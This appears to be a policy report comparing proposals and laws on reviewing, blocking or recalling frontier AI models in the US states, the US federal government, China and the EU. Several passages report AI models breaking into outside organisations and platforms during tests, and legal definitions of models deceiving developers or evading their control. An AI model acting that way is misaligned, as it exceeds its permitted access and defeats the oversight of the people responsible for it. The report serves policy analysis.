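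These duties do not include getting the board's approval, so a developer could release its model on day 46 even if the board had not responded. The board's best way to block a release would be through its standards. If it could require a model to meet a standard before release, releasing one that failed would be unlawful, and the bill would come close to requiring a licence. The board could test a dangerous model but not block its release if its standards covered only matters such as the security of a developer's computers.

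| Proposal | What the developer needs before release | Could the body refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley outline, 2023 | A licence | Yes |
| Romney bill, 2024 | A review, with approval presumed | Yes, with a reason |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Participation in federal testing | Only if the developer does not take part |
| Warner's July bill, 2026 | 21 days' access for the NSA | No |
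| Warner's September bill, 2026 | 45 days' access for the board, and a safety plan | Not directly, but it could enforce standards |

None of these is law. Warner and Schatz introduced their bill on 24 September, and Warner told reporters that passage "probably won't happen" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

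Cruz said that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. Schatz asked whether companies heading for the largest stock-market listings in history would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price. A redraft could meet Cruz's objection about who should decide by letting developers appeal to a court. His demand on state laws is harder to meet because it involves a separate negotiation.

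Cruz's objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote. On the same day, Hawley argued in The Washington Post for mandatory testing before deployment. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the wider negotiations had produced a draft with a power to block unsafe models. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September. Warner promised to keep pushing.

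### China's filing system

China has the largest working system of approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement applies to almost any public chatbot. A company that builds or uses a model without offering it to the public is exempt, so the system does not cover internal deployment.

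"Filing" is more than notification, because a provider cannot lawfully launch until the regulator accepts the filing. The provider submits its assessment and supporting documents to the CAC's provincial office, which tests the model before the national office makes the final decision. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba with large batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company said that it had failed the first time without a clear explanation, and that the process took months.

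The tests' numerical pass marks come from a technical document that a Chinese standards committee published in February 2024. A national standard based on that document took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document sets the following minimum requirements.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
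| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row is a sensible protection against a model that passes by refusing everything. Its questions include some on Chinese history, culture and the political system, so a provider cannot simply block those subjects.

Only the first eight of the document's 31 risks concern political and illegal content, such as subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights (including privacy) and answers that are too unreliable for uses such as medicine. The introduction also tells providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the document sets no separate pass mark for these dangers.

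The pass marks would also be far too low for such dangers, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a model that gave usable instructions for a weapon one time in ten would be a disaster. China's experience shows that a state can run compulsory reviews on a large scale, but not that it can detect catastrophic capabilities in time.

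The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Apps that use an already accepted model go through a simpler registration. The CAC does not publish the number of refusals, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from these totals. A refused provider has to revise its service and try again. If it launches anyway, officials can order it to suspend the service and can impose penalties under other laws.

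Recent changes have added to the system, but it still does not test for dangerous capabilities. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a general article on monitoring AI risks but no new approval step. In December 2025, the CAC proposed security assessments for companion chatbots, including when a service reaches a million registered users.

### The June order and the August framework

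In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review that developers can decline. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a major change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave three agencies 60 days to write classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet that threshold.

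A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for this review. The government helps choose the partners, who use the early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Public release usually comes later, so the public may wait more than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

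Section 3(c) of the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A developer can go ahead with a release if officials do not answer, and the order gives officials no power to stop it if they dislike what they find.

The agencies finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified. The White House also would not disclose what was in the framework itself, which is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. People familiar with the plan told POLITICO that it would exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost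 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

Secrecy is reasonable for the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well on them. It is harder to defend for the procedure, because a smaller developer cannot tell from public documents what it would have to submit, who would read it or what would happen after a bad result.

### Is the voluntary review a licence in practice?

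Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in June 2026 that the government's approach works as improvised licensing. The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for his view. Combs (2026) reports in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that OpenAI narrowed the model's rollout that month while the White House was pushing for limits on the latest models, and that this push was already drawing criticism. No statute required OpenAI to get permission, and the agencies had not yet finished the voluntary framework.

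A request from the White House can be effective without a licensing law. Fenwick notes that the federal government is an important customer for many AI companies. In the same month, the government also used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline. A developer may therefore choose a narrower release over an argument with officials, even if it thinks it would win in court.

Still, the comparison fails because the legal default is different. A licensing requirement would have made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 widely without approval. The June order did not, so officials who wanted to stop the release would have had to find some other power and use it in time. A developer with few government contracts and little fear of export controls could refuse to cooperate. One narrowed rollout cannot establish how often other developers would comply. If a developer released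 a model over officials' objections without consequences, that would count heavily against Ball's view.

He is right about the effect on a company that does give way. It faces the delay of a licence without the protections an applicant would normally have, such as published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a milder version of the point, that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a good deal of machinery for reviewing models before release. According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in August of opaque standards and haphazard responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

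The current arrangement is probably better described as bargaining under the threat of a stop order than as licensing. This should not reassure opponents of licensing much, because a statute with clear criteria could leave developers freer than they are under informal pressure.

### When does a review do more good than harm?

Reviewers can mistakenly approve a dangerous model or block a safe one. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often each mistake happens and how much harm each does. The following invented figures show how the calculation works.

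Suppose each new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. Without a review, the expected harm is 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion per model. Now suppose a review catches 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones, at a cost of $5 billion for each wrong stop. The review itself costs $0.2 billion per model. The expected cost per model is then:

- harm from dangerous models it misses: 0.3 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $0.3 billion
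- wrongly stopped safe models: 0.1 × 0.99 × $5 billion = $0.495 billion
- the review itself: $0.2 billion

The total is $0.995 billion, so the review saves only $5 million per model. A small change in any of the figures could reverse this result. For example, if waiting for a decision costs another $10 million per model, the review causes a net loss of $5 million per model.

| Change to one input | Net benefit of review per model |
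|---|---|
| No change | +$0.005 billion |
| Chance of danger is 2%, not 1% | +$0.71 billion |
| Chance of danger is 0.5% | −$0.35 billion |
| Harm is $1 trillion, not $100 billion | +$6.3 billion |
| Review catches 40%, not 70% | −$0.30 billion |
| Review wrongly stops 5%, not 10% | +$0.25 billion |
| Review wrongly stops 20% | −$0.49 billion |
| A wrong stop costs $1 billion, not $5 billion | +$0.40 billion |
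| Review costs $0.4 billion, not $0.2 billion | −$0.20 billion |

The size of the harm matters most and is also one of the hardest figures to estimate. People who agree on everything about how the agency works can still disagree about whether it should exist. Someone who expects an AI disaster to cost trillions of dollars will favour even a clumsy review, while someone who puts the chance of danger at one in a thousand will reject even quite a good one.

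The agency in this example would also look bad. Of every 1,000 models, 10 would be dangerous, and the agency would stop 7 of them, along with 99 of the 990 safe ones. About 14 of every 15 models it stopped would therefore be safe. Their developers would complain with good reason, while nobody could point to the disasters that the other stops had prevented. The agency would face strong pressure to approve more models, even if its decisions did more good than harm.

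Lawmakers can increase the savings from review without better tests. If a compute threshold exempted half of the models, all of them safe, the chance that a remaining model is dangerous would double to 2 percent, and the review would save $710 million per model examined. Letting developers fix their models and reapply quickly would reduce the cost of a wrong stop. Developers may also be more careful if they expect a review. If they fixed 2 of the 10 dangerous models before applying, the saving would rise from $5 million to $64 million per model.

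But the example also assumes that stopping a model prevents all of its harm. This assumption is wrong if the model does damage during tests or internal use, or if a foreign rival releases a similar one. If a quarter of the harm happened anyway, the benefit of catching dangerous models would fall from $0.7 billion to $0.525 billion per model, and the review would lose $0.17 billion.

### Capture, staff and the advantage of incumbents

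Critics of licensing worry that the largest companies would control the authority. Some of those companies helped promote licensing. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Such a request is a reason to keep the company out of the authority's decisions, though it does not prove bad faith, since a company can sincerely want a rule that also hurts its competitors.

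The 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley outline called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. Warner's July bill is riskier because it would give experts from AI companies seats on an advisory board that works out which capabilities are dangerous. Members could not vote on matters from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit, but a company's expert could still help write a general test that suited the company if the benefit was indirect.

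Conflict-of-interest rules also don't protect against pressure from politicians. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, a nominally independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration with such influence over a licensing body could delay approval for a company it disliked or rush it for one it favoured. Fixed terms for officials, published reasons for decisions and appeals to a court would make this harder. Cruz's demand for independent judges is therefore a good one, whatever his other motives for objecting.

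Lack of staff is a more practical problem. Romney's bill would have provided 50 technical experts. If each review took 45 days and developers submitted 20 models a year, two or three reviews would be under way at any time, with about 20 experts for each. If every substantial update needed its own review and applications rose to 200 a year, about 25 reviews would be under way at once, with two experts for each. Even good experts may lack adequate tests, as METR found when Mythos 5 solved some of its hardest tasks.

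An authority can bring in outside evaluators and charge applicants for the work. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would license these assessors instead of the models. This would increase the supply of expertise, but an assessor that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient. It would be safer for the authority to choose the assessor and pay it from a common fee.

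A licence can also protect large companies from smaller rivals. A $200 million review is a minor expense for a company with tens of billions in revenue, but it could put a start-up out of business. Delay also favours large companies, because they can rely on income from existing products while they wait. The August framework gave incumbents another small advantage, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft that most of their competitors had not.

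Exempting small companies would solve this, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Fees that rise with revenue would be better, because they keep every risky model inside the system. China's experience is mildly reassuring. Its compulsory review has accepted more than 700 services, which suggests that such review need not leave only a few companies in the market. But checking a chatbot's answers is cheap, and a serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could cost far more.

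## US state laws that set conditions on release

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models. Under all three laws, a developer can release a model without anyone's approval but must meet the conditions they set. As of December 2026, only California's SB 53 is in effect. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, except for parts of the Illinois law that take effect a year later.

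The conditions mostly concern documents. Two earlier texts prohibited the release of models that were too dangerous, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's legislature replaced the other.

### SB 1047 and the bar on unreasonable risk

California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, along with copies and fine-tuned versions. Its central clause would have barred a developer from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The clause also applied to the developer's own use of the model for anything except training it, evaluating it or complying with the law, so a company could not have kept a dangerous model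 in-house and used it to work on other products.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

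The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". American courts apply the same word in negligence cases, and one well-known test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that does $5 billion in damage, and a filter costing $1 million would remove four-fifths of that risk. The filter prevents $4 million in expected harm, so leaving it out is unreasonable under this test. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the filter prevents only $400,000 in expected harm, and leaving it out is reasonable. A judge would have had to choose between experts whose risk estimates differed by a factor of ten or more.

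The bill's other main term, "reasonable care", concerns the developer's conduct in putting safeguards in place, which the bill required developers to do with reasonable care. Courts could consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, but none of these factors was conclusive. As the bill was worded, a developer could have taken all this care and still have violated the bar on release, because the bar depended on the risk that remained.

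The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction to enforce the bill's prohibition, but could have prevented a dangerous release only by learning of the danger in time. The developer's signed statement of compliance, with its assessment of possible harms, would have been due up to 30 days after the model's first release or use. Before then, the state could have requested the full safety protocol or heard from an employee, whom the bill protected from retaliation.

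Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

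The first point is right about compute thresholds, but it is an odd reason for Newsom to have rejected this bill, since a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test that excludes still more developers. The difference in the duties the two bills impose probably explains his decisions better than the threshold does, because a badly aimed requirement to publish documents does much less harm than a badly aimed ban.

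### New York's bar did not survive

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with nearly the same clause. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons of mass destruction or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

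Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It repeals the whole article that contained the bar. The replacement, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no bar based on a model's risk.

The bar may have been in force for about a week. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, around 19 March 2026, and the amendment that moved the date to 1 January 2027 came eight days later.

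| | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar based on risk | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent that risk | The developer describes its own |
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | Covered if training cost over $5 million in computing | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
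| Developer's own use | Counts as deployment | Does not, though the framework must address its risks |
| Injunctions | The Attorney General could seek one | No such clause |

Along with the bar, New York dropped the original text's coverage of small distilled models and of laboratories that spent heavily on training but sold nothing. Companies get nearly the same rules in New York as in California, which has some value to them, but New York achieved this consistency by giving up most of what had made its law stricter.

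### What the three laws require

SB 53, SB 315 and the amended RAISE Act share their main definitions, including the compute threshold for a frontier model and the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a basic notice at release that covers details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. The general penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers, so smaller developers that ignore these duties face no fine under those clauses.

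A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before a release or extensive internal use, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. California and Illinois require the company to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which may give New York officials slightly stronger grounds to object to a vague document.

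The risk assessment summaries that the developer publishes at or before each release must cover the results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

Developers must report a serious incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

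Anthropic probably had no duty to report the break-ins by Claude models during tests to California as critical safety incidents, because nobody reported any deaths or injuries and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it disclosed. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, one change to the bill limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. New York's original text would have been more likely to cover the break-ins, because it included a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested, if this gave clear evidence of increased risk.

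Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

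Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law, but need not decide whether its models are safe enough to release. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having licensed auditors assess whether the developer has reduced risk adequately, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

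### Can any provision stop a release?

From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the programme's costs. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, but doesn't cover what the model can do. Neither law gives officials the power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

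California's nearest equivalent is the report due at release. The law prohibits releasing a model without this report, but does not prohibit release because of the results reported. A company could publish a summary showing a high risk of catastrophe and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed this.

None of the three laws specifically provides for an injunction against a release. They preserve remedies under other laws, and state attorneys general can sue over unlawful business practices. Such suits might help against a company that had broken its framework, but they would be of little use if the company had followed a weak one.

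New York's new office can also make rules under the act, but the additional requirements the act specifically mentions are for reporting and publication. The rulemaking power probably does not extend to banning models.

### Holding a company to its own framework

A real limit on release can therefore come only from the company's framework. If a company promises not to release a model above some level of risk, all three laws hold it accountable for keeping that promise as long as the promise is in effect.

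American privacy law has worked in a similar way since the late 1990s. The Federal Trade Commission treats a company that breaks its published privacy policy as having deceived its customers, even where no law required the promise. This made privacy policies enforceable, but it also gave companies a reason to write policies that were hard to break.

AI developers have the same incentive to keep their commitments vague, because exact ones carry more legal risk. Suppose Lab A's framework rules out release if novices who use the model score more than 20 percent higher on a test of weapons-related skills than novices who don't. Lab B's framework commits it only to "weigh such results carefully". Lab A would break the law by releasing a model at 25 percent, while Lab B could legally release one at 60 percent as long as it had weighed the result carefully.

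SB 1047 would have required protocols to state their requirements objectively, and specifically enough for an outsider to readily tell whether the company had followed them. The later laws have no such rule, so Illinois's auditors will have to work with whatever wording the developer chose.

This approach still has advantages over voluntary frameworks. A company can no longer quietly ignore its framework, and its staff can report violations with legal protection in California and Illinois. A company also breaks the law if it makes false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Companies can update their frameworks as the science changes, without waiting for a legislature. These rules make a careful company's promises more reliable, but they do much less about a company that promises little.

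### Editing the framework before release

Suppose that in March 2028, when all three laws will apply in full, a large developer has promised in its framework not to release any model above risk level 3. On 1 March, tests put a new model at level 4. On 3 March, the company changes the framework to allow release at level 4 with extra monitoring, and on 4 March it releases the model.

| Law | Edit, then release | Release, then edit |
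|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unlawful if the risk is unreasonable | Same, and a breach of the protocol |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text (replaced) | Unlawful if the risk is unreasonable | Same, and probably a failure to implement the protocol |
| SB 53 (in force) | Allowed, with disclosure | Breach of the framework |
| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Allowed, with disclosure | Breach of the framework |
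| SB 315 (framework duty from January 2028) | Allowed, with disclosure and a yearly audit | Breach of the framework |

Under the two discarded texts, the company would still have had to defend the release on its merits even after editing its limit, because a court would have asked whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. The old limit would have been evidence against the company, but not proof, since a company can set a limit too low.

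Under the three enacted laws, whether the company complies depends on whether it edits its framework before releasing the model. If it releases on 2 March and edits on 3 March, it has violated its framework. If it instead edits on 3 March and releases on 4 March, it has complied, although the model, the test result and the danger are the same. It must publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days of the edit, by 2 April, which is 29 days after the release.

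The company's report on 4 March must summarise the level 4 result, so anyone who compares it with the framework still on the company's website will see a contradiction. An attorney general could argue that the old version binds the company until the new one appears, because the laws require the company to publish the framework it follows. Leaving the old promise online during the release might also be a misleading statement about compliance. However, the 30-day period seems to allow a change to take effect before it is published. A well-advised company would avoid the dispute by publishing the edit and its justification on 3 March.

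In Illinois, the auditor would probably record the edit but not treat it as a deviation, because the law permits it. A company could prevent the problem by adopting a stricter framework, for example one in which it promises 60 days' notice before loosening any threshold. Breaking that promise would be a violation. But the promise would be voluntary, and the company could later edit it too, after giving the notice.

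Legislators could close most of this gap by adding a rule that a loosened threshold takes effect only some weeks after publication and never applies to a model the company has already tested. This rule would sometimes delay a harmless model because the old threshold was badly drawn. Legislators could let an official grant exceptions, but a developer whose model exceeds the old threshold would then need permission to release it, which would be a licensing requirement for the riskiest models.

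### Implementation so far

Of the three states, only California has a year of experience with its law, and most of what its officials have received is confidential. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, with anonymised and combined details. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029. Only the Attorney General can sue for California's civil penalty, so enforcement depends heavily on that office's priorities and technical staff.

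Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026, supports the law's basic approach, in which companies design the safety practices and disclose their evidence because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies check that evidence. But the report treats much of the law's effect as undecided, since California still has to work out how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. These early choices will shape the system for years. The report also concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

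In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey also favors starting with mandatory transparency. He argues that it suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. These are good reasons to begin with disclosure but weaker reasons to stop there, because a developer can change a commitment just before it would apply.

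## Government power to block or recall a model

A developer can meet every condition in a law like SB 53 and still release a dangerous model. A stop order lets the government step in when that happens.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has had the power to block or recall a model since 2 August 2026. The United States has no equivalent power written for AI, only proposals in bills, drafts and outlines. Its government has relied on older statutes, such as export control laws.

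### From designation to recall in the EU

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the compute threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

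The Commission's AI Office can then take three steps:

1. Under Article 91, it can require documents, such as test results and technical descriptions.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents are not enough, or investigate a systemic risk directly. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can request measures from the provider.

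The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on recall has no such condition, so read literally, it lets the Commission request a recall without evaluating the model first. The recall must still be "necessary and appropriate", like every measure under the article, and EU judges would probably object if a milder measure would have worked.

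The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it back from existing customers or disables it. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can do both by switching the model off, but neither works on copies of published weights.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the case. This power may be the most useful part of the article, because it can turn a company's promise into a limit that the company can no longer change. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this process to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations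 by promising to change their behaviour.

According to the recital on enforcement, also reproduced by Springlex, providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product safety checks. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent. A provider could probably challenge a measure in the EU's General Court, but the measure would stay in effect during the case unless the judges suspended it. Article 93 sets no expiry date for measures.

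### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers show they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory decides in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept and commits to develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead.

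This commitment is firmer than anything the American state laws require. But as with the frameworks under those laws, the company writes the criteria and decides whether its model meets them. Because the Commission enforces the Act rather than the Code, a company that broke its commitment would mainly lose the easiest way to show that it complies with the Act, and could expect more questions. Christoph notes that providers that refuse to sign already face more information requests.

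### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. These concerned incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model entered three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

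Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The break-ins happened during tests, and Article 93's strongest measures concern a model's availability on the market, so a company that has never offered its model to anyone has nothing to withdraw or recall.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, it had not announced a recall or any other measure under Article 93. Four months with these powers is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use them, since it issued no fines in the first year of its similar powers over large online platforms.

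Staffing is a better reason for doubt. The unit that evaluates these models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Christoph. The office also relies on others to tell it about problems. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The Commission has since opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

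This year's amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, did not change the recall power in Article 93, according to the official consolidated text of 27 July. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The version under negotiation in May would also have put the AI Office in charge of many products built on a provider's own models, which would have left its staff less time for the models themselves.

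### The American proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, which offers legislators a set of options rather than one design. Under the main option, an agency would review the reports of developers and their independent evaluators. Anthropic (2026) lists four findings that would let it act:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified.
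- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to sue instead of acting alone. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. That restriction would have a serious drawback, because government testers who found a danger that the evaluator had missed could do nothing about it.

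The most detailed American stop order is in the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its harm threshold is essentially the same as SB 53's. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Another House bill from July would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar emergency power, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following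 OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar held the Senate talks that stalled in September. Their bill would let the government block models, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let companies challenge a block in federal court. The senators had published no text, and Stan reported that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to Everett and Gold. The harm threshold, standard of proof and time limit therefore remain open.

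Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The framework is not yet a bill. At a hearing earlier in the year, she argued that federal agencies and the national laboratories must lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. If a law followed that approach, the evidence for a stop order would come from the government instead of from evaluators that developers hire.

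### Anthropic's October draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

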